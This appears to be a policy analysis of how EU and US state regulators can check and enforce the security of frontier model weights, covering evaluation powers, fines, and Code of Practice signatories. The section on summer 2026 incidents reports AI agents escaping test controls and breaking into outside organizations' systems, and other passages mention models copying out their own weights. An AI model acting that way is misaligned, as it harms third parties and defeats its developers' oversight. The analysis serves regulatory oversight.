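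Providers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's site, WSGR Data Advisor. An official should therefore check a model's release date before asking why a particular measure is missing.

### Evaluating a model from the inside

According to the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, the Office can evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states. It can do so to check compliance if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, so an ordinary check of weight security has to start with a request for documents. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks in the EU, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

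Article 92 mentions access to source code and access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other software use a model. API access alone would be of little use for checking weight security.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed rules for evaluations, goes much further. It lets the Commission request access to the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, as well as every level of access that the developer's own employees have. To check whether the developer's documents are accurate, an evaluator with that access could log in as an ordinary researcher and try to open the weights, read the encryption settings on the live servers, or search the storage systems for copies that the register omits.

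A developer could contest the scope of this access. The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and the developer might argue that evaluating a model doesn't require an administrator's login. The Commission could answer most of this objection by stating in its decision that the objective is to assess cybersecurity under Article 55. The developer might also argue that a backup server or a research cluster doesn't "host" the model, but this argument is weaker because the regulation lists hosting infrastructure only as an example of what the Commission may request.

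The Commission can also require a developer to switch off logging of what the evaluators do. This is sensible when testing a model's behavior, since a company that could watch the test might prepare the model for it. But it could be dangerous when testing weight security, because logs are one of the main ways to notice a theft. Anyone who stole an evaluator's password while the logs were off could copy the weights without leaving a record. The regulation allows the Commission to have logging switched off only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require, so officials checking security should probably leave the logs on.

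The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. Before doing so, it must assess their information security and consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert in writing.

### Can officials enter the building?

Articles 91 to 93 give the Office no power to enter or search a developer's premises or compel its staff to give interviews. The closest power is access to hosting infrastructure under the implementing regulation. That might support a visit to a data center, but the regulation doesn't mention buildings, and the developer would receive a written decision with a deadline beforehand. A company with two weeks' notice could close old accounts and delete unlisted copies before the evaluators logged in. The evaluators might still find traces of the cleanup if they asked for logs from before the notice.

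Physical security is the hardest part to check remotely. An evaluator in Brussels can read a server's encryption settings over a network connection but can't tell whether a cleaner could walk out with one of its disks.

July's Digital Omnibus gave the Office the power to inspect premises, but under a different part of the Act. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists on-site inspections among the new powers, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* ties them to the Office's supervision of certain AI systems under Article 75(1). These systems are products such as chatbots, rather than the models inside them, and include those whose maker also developed the underlying model.

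An inspector could therefore have grounds to visit a company because of its chatbot, and might find the weights on the same servers. The developer could reply that its duty to protect the weights comes from Article 55, which applies to models, so the inspector has no authority to ask about them. Nobody has tested this argument. The procedural rules for the new powers were still a draft on 19 November, when the Future of Life Institute published *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*. Most of the leading developers are also American, and EU officials can't inspect a building in the United States without permission.

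### Requiring a developer to fix a problem

Article 93 fits weight security awkwardly. In the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the Commission can request three things:

- measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU;
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about one;
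- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

The first item omits Article 55, which contains the duty to protect the model. If a developer admitted in a reply that it keeps unencrypted copies of its weights, the Commission couldn't, on a literal reading, order it to encrypt them under Article 55. It would first have to evaluate the model and find a serious concern. Withdrawing the model from the market would do little to prevent a theft, since the weights would stay on the same servers.

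The Commission can still enforce the duty by opening proceedings that may end in a fine. The implementing regulation also lets it order interim measures before opening proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act.

The provision on commitments may be the most useful. During a structured dialogue, a developer can offer to take measures against a systemic risk, and the Commission can make that offer binding. For example, a company might promise to encrypt every copy of its weights by 1 March and to cut the number of people with direct access from 400 to 50. The Commission could then check compliance against those targets instead of arguing over what "adequate" means.

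### The incidents of summer 2026

The Office gained its powers just after several developers lost control of models during tests. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that more than 700 agents escaped OpenAI's controls when its models hacked Hugging Face in July, and downloaded four private code repositories. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found three escapes, in which its models gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. It attributed the escapes to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the models connected to the internet. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

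None of these incidents was a theft of weights. The models broke into other organizations' systems, and their own weights stayed where they were.

### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

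Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, explained the questions in an interview that week. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission wanted to make sure developers had good cybersecurity and physical protection for their models. Virkkunen said this was above all about how they prevent humans or AI from stealing the model. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release.

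Virkkunen's mention of possible theft by AI is consistent with the Code, which counts a model that copies out its own weights as an insider threat. A developer that described only its defenses against human hackers would have answered only part of the question.

Virkkunen didn't name the companies that received the safety request. The Commission sent it to some developers of the most advanced models, but not to every provider, because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. The lack of a request therefore doesn't indicate whether a company's security is good or bad. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral didn't immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

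The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. These companies had failed to publish the required summary of their training data or to answer earlier informal questions. Some news reports merged the two sets of requests. For example, Borak (2026) wrote in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies had received requests about safety, security and training. Many of those companies may never have had to answer questions about their weights.

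The word "simple" in the title could also mislead, because in EU competition law a company may decline to answer a "simple request", although it risks a fine if its answer is misleading. Article 91 doesn't separate simple requests from others, and Euractiv reports that companies are legally obliged to answer. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company then risks a fine for failing to reply.

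### Follow-up questions and replies

The Commission has since pressed OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. In mid-October, Virkkunen told a conference in Dublin that the Office had sent requests about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", the same subjects as in August. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that the Office had found the two companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. Some outlets therefore date the first requests to October, but Euractiv and Mätzler both place them in August.

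According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The question about changed practices is the most useful for weight security because a change leaves records. If a company replies that it blocked outbound connections from its test servers on 1 August, the Office can ask for the record of that change and the traffic logs from before and after it.

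OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied, but the Commission has not announced any conclusions. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission could open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Any proceedings would concern models that attacked other organizations, so they might reveal little about how well the two companies guard their weights.

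### Models that are still in testing

The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such failures.

The dispute matters for weight security because a developer's most valuable weights may belong to a model it hasn't released yet. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) argues that, under the Act's definitions, the duties in Chapter V, including cybersecurity, depend on placing a model on the market. If that is right, a developer could refuse to tell the Office how it protects an unreleased model. Recital 115 suggests otherwise, since it refers to protection "along the entire model lifecycle", where appropriate.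 Recitals are explanatory text and aren't binding, but courts use them to interpret a law.

The American state laws clearly cover these weights because they apply to "unreleased" ones. The regulator with the strongest inspection powers may therefore have a weaker legal basis than the states for asking about the models most worth stealing.

### Staff and security expertise

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams when its powers took effect, with 34 people on the regulation and compliance team and 38 on the AI safety team. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a count of 36 for the unit that evaluates models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that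 works on AI risk, similarly estimated that about 35 people work on enforcement.

If the Code's drafters were right that about 5 to 15 companies provide models with systemic risk, 38 safety staff amount to between two and eight people per company. These staff also have to consider biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain to increase the staff supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030.

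These figures don't show how many people could examine the security of a data center. The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser, but the adviser's role is to support model testing and evaluation. It can also hire outside experts, although the Act's criteria emphasize expertise in AI. To check weight security, the Commission would do better to choose professional penetration testers.

Tips could make up for some of the shortage. Mätzler reports that the Office has launched tools for complaints and for whistleblowers, and a reporting channel for downstream providers, the companies that build products on someone else's model. An engineer who reports an unencrypted copy of the weights on a particular cluster could save the Office months of general questions. Downstream providers will usually know less, since most use the model through its API. But a few run custom copies in their own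 data centers and could report that the developer sent the weights without adequate protection.

Like an auditor, the Office becomes a target for spies once it holds details of developers' security. Under the implementing regulation, a company that faces preliminary findings can have a few named outside lawyers and technical experts read the Commission's unredacted file, which could include competitors' documents. The lawyers and experts must promise confidentiality, and the Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances, which should cover a list of a competitor's unpatched servers.

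### Dialogue first or compulsion first

The reasons for regulators to start with dialogue are mostly practical. A regulator with few staff learns more per hour from talking to a frank engineer than from reading 300 pages edited by a law firm, and engineers become less frank once anything they say could lead to a fine. Dialogue also gets problems fixed sooner. A company told in a meeting that its backup server is exposed can secure it that afternoon, but it may consult its lawyers first if it expects enforcement proceedings.

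Critics worry developers will conclude that the Office never goes further. Touzet told Tech Policy Press that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years, and urged regulators to concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident. Christoph draws a similar lesson from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's duties taking effect. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph says platforms that might have treated compliance as a formality adjusted once they saw the Commission use its powers.

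The case for regulators using compulsory powers early, before any incident, is stronger for weight security than for most other risks. Researchers and journalists can notice when a model gives dangerous answers, because it does so in public. Weak protection of weights may produce no visible sign until someone steals them, and by then no EU order can get the copy back.

That supports asking early, as the Office did, but it less clearly supports starting with fines. A reasonable next step would be a small evaluation of one developer's security under Article 92, in which a few experts with live access to the permission system spend a week comparing it with the developer's written answers. Even one such evaluation would give other developers a reason to check their own answers. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, The Future Society, Pour Demain and others ask for something close to this. They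 want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines, and to build the capacity to verify developers' claims.

### What the American states can ask for

The three state laws mainly require developers to send certain documents to a state agency, and the attorney general can sue developers that break the law. None of the laws appears to give officials a routine right to enter a data center or log in to a developer's systems before an incident.

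| Authority | What developers send | What officials can demand before an incident | Who can examine the systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Office | Model Reports from the Code's signatories; reports of serious incidents | Documents and answers under Article 91 | The Office or its experts, under Article 92 |
| California: Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | Incident reports and summaries of risk assessments for internal use, both to the Office of Emergency Services | Documents, by subpoena, if the Attorney General is investigating a suspected violation | Nobody under SB 53 |
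| New York: office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | Incident reports, from 2027 | Possibly documents, under the Attorney General's general powers | Nobody routinely |
| Illinois: Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | Incident reports, from 2027; redacted audit reports, from 2028 | The audit report, with redactions | The developer's own auditor, from 2028 |

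Under general state law, California's Attorney General can subpoena documents while investigating a possible violation, before filing a lawsuit and even if no weights have been stolen. If a whistleblower reported that a developer had broken a published promise to encrypt its weights, the office could demand the encryption records. But the office needs some reason to investigate, and a developer's framework rarely provides one if it is vague. Attorneys general can also write to a company, as Iowa's did to OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident, but the company isn't legally required to respond.

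New York's choice of agency could matter because the Department of Financial Services' staff may know more about inspecting a company's security than the AI Office's staff. The department examines banks and insurers and has enforced cybersecurity rules for them since 2017. However, the RAISE Act doesn't put AI developers under the same supervision as banks, and the new office it creates will begin by receiving reports.

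California and Illinois count the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so they may not learn of other thefts. The EU Code is much stricter and requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of weights by an outsider or by the model itself, within five days of learning of it. A Californian signatory could therefore have to report a theft to the AI Office but not to California's Office of Emergency Services.

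## Penalties and how much they deter

A developer that neglects the security of its weights risks a fine of hundreds of millions of dollars in the EU, but usually no more than a few million in an American state. By early December 2026, no authority had announced a fine or an order over weight security under any of the four laws. California's Attorney General had been able to sue since January and the Commission had been able to fine since August, while New York's and Illinois's penalties had yet to take effect. The EU's first case may well come from the summer's incidents, although those were not thefts of weights. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the incidents as a test of the rules.

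### The maximum fines

| Law | Maximum | Who can pursue it | What can lead to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission, which imposes the fine itself | Inadequate protection; missing or false answers; refusing access for an evaluation; ignoring a requested measure |
| California | $1 million per violation | The Attorney General, in court | Breaking one's own framework; missing documents or reports; false statements |
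| New York | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | The Attorney General, in court | Same as California |
| Illinois | Same as New York | The Attorney General, in court | Same as California, plus skipping the annual audit |

All of these laws can be enforced even if no one has been harmed. If a developer promises in its framework to encrypt every copy of its weights and leaves one unencrypted, a state can sue even if no thief ever finds that copy. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, however, the Commission can fine a provider only if it shows that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

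The €15 million figure is the maximum fine only for providers with a turnover below €500 million, because above that 3% of turnover is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at over €9 billion. The percentage is lower than in the Digital Services Act (6%) or the EU's data protection law (4%). But the Commission alone decides on AI Act fines, while the data protection law is enforced by 27 national authorities, which has slowed enforcement.

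Article 101 sets the same ceiling, 3% of turnover, for failing to comply with a request for information or denying access for an evaluation as for breaching the security duty. Christoph gives a lower ceiling for the first two, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. Those figures probably come from another part of the Act, since Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* lists them among the general penalties and treats fines for model providers separately. A lower ceiling for false answers would have given providers a reason to lie, because one with a turnover of $30 billion could have risked a fine of up to $300 million by hiding an unencrypted copy of its weights and up to $900 million by admitting to it.

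### How the Commission sets a fine

When it sets a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and any commitments the provider made under the Code. Article 101 doesn't specify whether those commitments should raise or lower the fine, or by how much. Following the Code would most likely lower it, since a developer that keeps a register of its weights and reviews access every six months has probably committed a less serious breach than one that does neither. But a signatory that ignored a measure would struggle to claim it didn't know the measure was necessary, so its signature could help the Commission prove negligence.

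Signing may also lower the chance of a formal investigation. According to Christoph, the Commission promises in its guidelines to trust signatories more, while other providers can expect more requests for information.

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

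The European Commission normally has five years from the day a breach ends to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. If a developer left weights unencrypted until March 2027 and the Commission formally requested information about them in 2030, the Commission could impose a fine until 2035. This helps when a theft is discovered late, although any litigation would be about security systems that the developer had long since replaced.

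### What counts as one violation

The *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026) ties the penalty to the severity of the violation but doesn't explain how to count violations. If a developer promised two approvals for each access to the weights, and its logs showed 40 accesses with only one approval each, the Attorney General could count one violation or 40. Counting 40 would raise the maximum penalty from $1 million to $40 million.

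The same 40 accesses could cost up to $118 million in New York or Illinois if every violation after the first is penalized at the higher rate for later violations. A developer would argue that the higher rate applies only after a court has penalized it once. Neither New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) nor Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* settles the question.

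Lawyers describe these amounts differently. The law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King calls New York's penalties "modest" and reports that the governor pressed for large reductions during negotiations. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns companies approaching the Illinois law's thresholds that they could face "substantial fines". Company size explains much of the difference. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that has just passed $500 million, but about 0.003% for one with $30 billion.

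### Who can complain or sue

New York and Illinois rule out private lawsuits under their acts, and in California only the Attorney General can seek the penalty. A customer whose data leaked along with a model would have to rely on a contract or another law. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* notes that whistleblowers can still sue over retaliation.

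According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), companies that build products on a model can complain to the Commission about breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which include the cybersecurity duty. If the Commission opens proceedings in response and later wants to close them without a fine, it must first hear the complainant's views, but the complainant can't force it to impose one.

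### Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw a model

The Commission can fine a provider that refuses a request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Withdrawing a model does little to protect its weights, but the threat of withdrawal is a strong deterrent. If a developer with an annual turnover of $30 billion earned $6 billion of it from one model in the EU, two months off the market would cost it $1 billion in sales, more than the maximum fine.

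The Commission can order urgent interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It might do this if a developer had just had one model stolen and was about to put its successor on the same unprotected servers, but probably not if the developer merely had a weak security policy and no sign of an intruder.

The Commission can reopen a case it had closed if the provider breaks binding commitments it agreed to, or if the provider misled the Commission. For example, a developer that promised to encrypt its backups but encrypted only half of them could face the original case again.

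The penalty sections of the three state acts don't mention injunctions, court orders to do something or stop doing it. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) provides injunctions only for whistleblowers, who can ask a court to stop retaliation while their case continues. But all three acts preserve remedies under other laws. California's Unfair Competition Law, for instance, lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop unlawful business practices, and breaking SB 53 would arguably be one. A court order to encrypt every copy by a certain date would do more for security than a $1 million penalty, provided the developer had promised encryption.

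New York and Illinois also bar large frontier developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a license, but neither act provides for withdrawing the statement because of poor security. The penalty specifically for not filing a statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

### Extra time for older models

Providers that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as WSGR Data Advisor explains. Until then, the Commission will have difficulty fining a provider for poor protection of that model. Providers of newer models had to comply from the start, but the Commission probably can't fine them now for a breach that ended before August 2026, because its power to fine didn't yet apply.

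The delay probably leaves few weights unprotected. If a company stores a model from May 2025 and another from October 2025 on the same badly secured server, the Commission can act on the newer one, and fixing the server would protect both. The delay matters more for old models that are stored separately. But by August 2027, some of these may be weaker than the best downloadable model, and the Code's security commitment wouldn't cover those anyway.

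California has no equivalent delay. Its law requires a framework that applies to the developer's frontier models, whenever the developer released them.

### Is a $50 million security program worth the cost?

A hypothetical developer with a worldwide turnover of $30 billion would face a maximum EU fine of 3% of that turnover, or $900 million. It could spend $50 million on better weight security. If the program's only benefit were to remove the risk of a fine, it would be worth its cost when the chance of the maximum fine would otherwise be above 50/900, or about 5.6%.

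Avoiding the penalty for a single violation in California could never justify the program, because even if the $1 million penalty were certain, it would be far less than the program's $50 million cost. The table repeats the calculation for other penalties.

| Penalty the program would avoid | Amount | Chance above which the program is worth its cost |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum EU fine | $900 million | 5.6% |
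| EU fine at a tenth of the maximum | $90 million | 56% |
| One violation in California | $1 million | Never |
| One first violation in each of the three states | $3 million | Never |
| 40 violations in California | $40 million | Never |
| 40 violations in Illinois, 39 of them at the higher rate | $118 million | 42% |

The EU's advantage depends heavily on how close its fines come to the maximum. A provider that cooperated and had no earlier breaches would probably pay much less. The program may also reduce the risk without removing it. If it lowered the chance of the maximum fine from 8% to 4%, it would save the company $36 million on average, less than the program costs.

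State penalties can still encourage cheap improvements. Closing former employees' accounts might cost $100,000, and a $1 million penalty would justify that if the chance of paying it was above 10%. Higher state penalties could backfire, because they apply to promises in the developer's own framework, and a company that risked $900 million for each broken promise would probably make fewer promises. This is less of a problem in the EU, where the duty applies whatever the developer has promised.

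Better security does more than prevent fines, because a theft also hurts the developer. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $2 billion in lost sales, and the program makes a theft one percentage point less likely. The program is then worth $20 million to the company. If the same theft would cost everyone else another $8 billion, for instance through cyberattacks with the stolen model, the program is worth $100 million to society, twice its $50 million price. The company would still not buy it without a further incentive worth $30 million. The maximum EU fine would provide that incentive if the program made the fine about 3.3 percentage points less likely.

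Reputation and contracts also give developers a reason to comply. Steptoe warns that a company that breaks California's law could lose goodwill among people who use AI. Losing 0.2% of its sales would cost the hypothetical developer $60 million a year, more than it would spend on the whole program. Business customers can also write security requirements into their contracts and leave if the developer breaks them. These losses could easily exceed any state penalty, so a lawsuit that leads to a $1 million payment might still deter a company by publicizing what it did wrong.

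But customers can react only to thefts they hear about, and companies have more reason to keep quiet about thefts that would do more damage to their reputations. Keeping quiet would break a Code signatory's commitments but usually wouldn't violate the state laws.

### Why theft is hard to punish

A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice the theft, and regulators are even less likely to. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Hugging Face was an outside victim that could raise the alarm, but when someone steals weights, the developer may at first be the only victim.

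If the theft is discovered, the regulator still has to prove that the developer broke the law. The theft would hardly show negligence if a foreign intelligence agency got in through a software flaw that nobody else knew about, but it might be much better evidence if the thief used a flaw that the software's maker had fixed two years earlier.

A theft is evidence of weak security, but it isn't conclusive. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 developers have weak security and a 10% chance of a theft each year, while the other 800 have strong security and a 1% chance. On average, 20 thefts a year would hit the weak group and eight would hit the strong one. Most victims would therefore have weak security, but a regulator that fined every victim would be wrong in eight cases out of 28.

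The state laws add another obstacle, because losing the weights is not a violation in itself. The attorney general has to show that the developer broke a promise or made a false statement. New York's act also lets a developer argue that someone else, such as a thief, was responsible for any harm. That argument shouldn't defeat a claim that the developer broke its own framework, since the developer must keep its promises whether or not anyone exploits the lapse.

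Most of the evidence of a breach is on the developer's own computers. A company that keeps few logs might therefore leave investigators without proof, when detailed logs could have shown that an administrator ignored three warnings. Regulators can reduce this advantage by treating poor record-keeping as a breach where the Code or the developer's framework requires logs. They can also act before a theft, while they can still find an unencrypted copy of the weights or a former employee's working account.

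## Which developers signed the EU Code, and which chapters

A company that signs the Code's Safety and Security chapter accepts a detailed standard for protecting weights, and the Commission can then check whether the company follows it. Six leading developers have signed the whole Code. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, while Meta and the main Chinese developers haven't signed any of it.

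| Developer | Safety and Security chapter | Transparency and Copyright chapters | How it can show that it protects weights adequately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | Signed | Signed | By following the Code |
| xAI | Signed | Not signed | By following the Code |
| Meta | Not signed | Not signed | By other means |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | Not signed | Not signed | By other means, for any model with systemic risk that they offer in the EU |

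The table reflects the European Commission's list as of 9 September 2026. Chinese developers release many of their models for download, and the Code's security commitment stops applying to a model once its weights are public. Their absence from the list therefore matters mostly for models they keep private or haven't released yet.

### Why the list got shorter

On 4 August 2025, the European Commission listed 26 companies plus xAI as signatories. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counted 29 signatories, including xAI, in early February 2026. By 1 August, the day before enforcement began, the Commission listed 21 plus xAI.

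Eight small firms had disappeared from the list of signatories: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. One company, AI Studio Delta, had joined.

The Commission gives no explanation on its page. The eight may have withdrawn, which signatories can do at any time under the Commission's guidance on signing. Or the Commission may have removed firms that don't provide a general-purpose model. It had invited "potential future" providers to sign as well as existing ones, so some of the eight may never have had a model that the Code covered.

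The drop matters little for weight security because no leading developer left. But anyone checking the list should save a dated copy, since the current version doesn't show who has left.

### What the developers said about signing

Mistral AI was the first leading developer to commit to the Code. OpenAI became the second on 11 July 2025, the day after the Commission published the Code, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

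Meta refused to sign a week later. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach*, 2025). According to OODA Loop, he added that this "over-reach" would "throttle" the development of frontier models in Europe, a concern he shared with companies that had asked the EU for a delay. He did not mention protecting weights in either passage.

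Kaplan's objection is stronger against the Code's specific measures than against protecting weights at all. Article 55 already requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it doesn't mention a register of every copy or a review of access every six months. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the Code isn't legally binding and that it describes itself as helping providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones". Still, if proving compliance another way is much more work, a company may feel it has little choice but to accept measures the Act doesn't list.

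Meta has accepted other commitments of this kind. The European Commission lists it as a signatory of a separate 2026 code on marking AI-generated content, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Meta also joined the White House Accord.

xAI's objections concerned other parts of the rules. In a statement quoted by Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company wrote that it "supports AI safety" but found other requirements of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach. On weights, xAI has accepted the same commitments as the companies that signed everything.

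Google signed, but in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* it worried about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. The worry about trade secrets could apply to weight security, since a signatory has to describe its security measures to the AI Office in its Model Report, but Google didn't make that connection. According to Silicon Canals, Microsoft's Nanna-Louise Linde wrote that the company was signing to build trust in its models, but that the AI Act "would benefit from simplification".

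In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI made its signature conditional on the AI Board approving the Code as it stood. It also asked for compliance to be as simple as possible for European start-ups. It called its Preparedness Framework a "safety and security protocol" but didn't discuss how it protects weights. A year later, in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its Frontier Governance Framework explains how its safety and security practices "align" with legal requirements, including the Code, which is a weaker claim than saying they comply.

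Of these companies, only Anthropic mentioned a specific security standard in explaining its decision. It welcomed the Code as a baseline for transparency and argued that good policies have to stay flexible, citing a recent update to its Responsible Scaling Policy that clarified which attackers its ASL-3 Security Standard covers. The Code limits such changes. A signatory can revise its Security Goal, but the Goal must always cover insiders and non-state outsiders as the Code's glossary defines them.

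### What a signature commits a company to

Developers that sign the Safety and Security chapter agree to Commitment 6 on protecting model weights, which includes a Security Goal and a list of measures. The commitment applies to any model with systemic risk that is at least as capable as the best model available for download.

Many of the signatories probably have no model covered by this chapter. The Commission describes it as relevant only to "the small number of providers of the most advanced models", but the signatories include Fastweb, an Italian telecommunications company, and Bria AI, which makes image generators.

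A company that neither develops a model with systemic risk nor intends to can still sign the chapter. The European Commission then expects it to specify which of its models the measures will cover. The public list doesn't show which companies have done this, or which models they chose. A customer who sees Fastweb on the list therefore can't conclude that it has promised to protect any particular model's weights.

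The Commission's guidance also gave signatories some leeway on timing. Its only example was weight security, where it acknowledged that companies might need time to implement the cybersecurity measures in Commitment 6. The AI Office wouldn't necessarily treat a signatory with unfinished measures as having broken its commitments, and would instead consider it to be acting in good faith. The Commission justified this by saying that the Code had only just come out. That was a good reason in August 2025, but it is much less convincing now that companies have had the text for almost 17 months.

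The guidance sets no end date for this leeway. If a signatory says it is still working on its register of copies, a checker should ask when the work began, when it will finish, and what protects the unregistered copies in the meantime. A company with a dated plan and steady progress has a much better case than one that started only when asked.

A signature also covers only one version of the Code. The AI Office will review the text at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any update. If a 2027 update required stronger protection against state-backed thieves, for instance, a company that had signed only the 2025 version wouldn't have agreed to that requirement.

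### Does signing create a presumption of conformity?

Under Article 55, a developer that follows European harmonised standards, which are formal technical standards that the Commission requests from standards bodies, gets a "presumption of conformity". This means that authorities assume the developer meets the legal requirements those standards cover unless they can show otherwise. Signing the Code doesn't create this presumption.

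The Commission says providers "may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance" with Articles 53 and 55, but they must still demonstrate it themselves. They lose this benefit for any chapter they opt out of. In a statement quoted by TechInformed, the Commission promised a lighter burden and more legal certainty to providers who "sign *and adhere* to the Code" (emphasis added).

The distinction would matter if a signatory followed every listed measure and a thief still got in easily. If the measures came from a harmonised standard, the company would be presumed to comply with the law. The Code gives it no such presumption, but the company would still have a strong argument because the Commission has found the Code adequate.

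The difference is probably small day to day. The European Commission promises to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code, so a company that does has little to fear. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that observers expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

### What happens to a company that refuses

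Article 55 applies to Meta, which didn't sign the Code, as much as to Google, which did. A provider that doesn't sign must show that it complies by other adequate means and report its measures to the AI Office. The Commission also expects it to explain why those measures are sufficient, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code.

A company that rejects the Code may therefore still go through it line by line. Suppose Meta has no central register of copies but runs software that searches its storage for weights every night. In a gap analysis, Meta would note the missing register and argue that the nightly search is at least as good. xAI could propose the same substitute under the Code but would have to justify it in its Model Report. The main difference is that xAI has promised to meet the Code's objective, while Meta could argue that Article 55 doesn't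 require meeting that objective.

The AI Office may not accept that argument. Mätzler concludes from the August 2026 requests for information that the Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". On that view, refusing to sign changes how a company proves compliance much more than it changes the standard it must meet.

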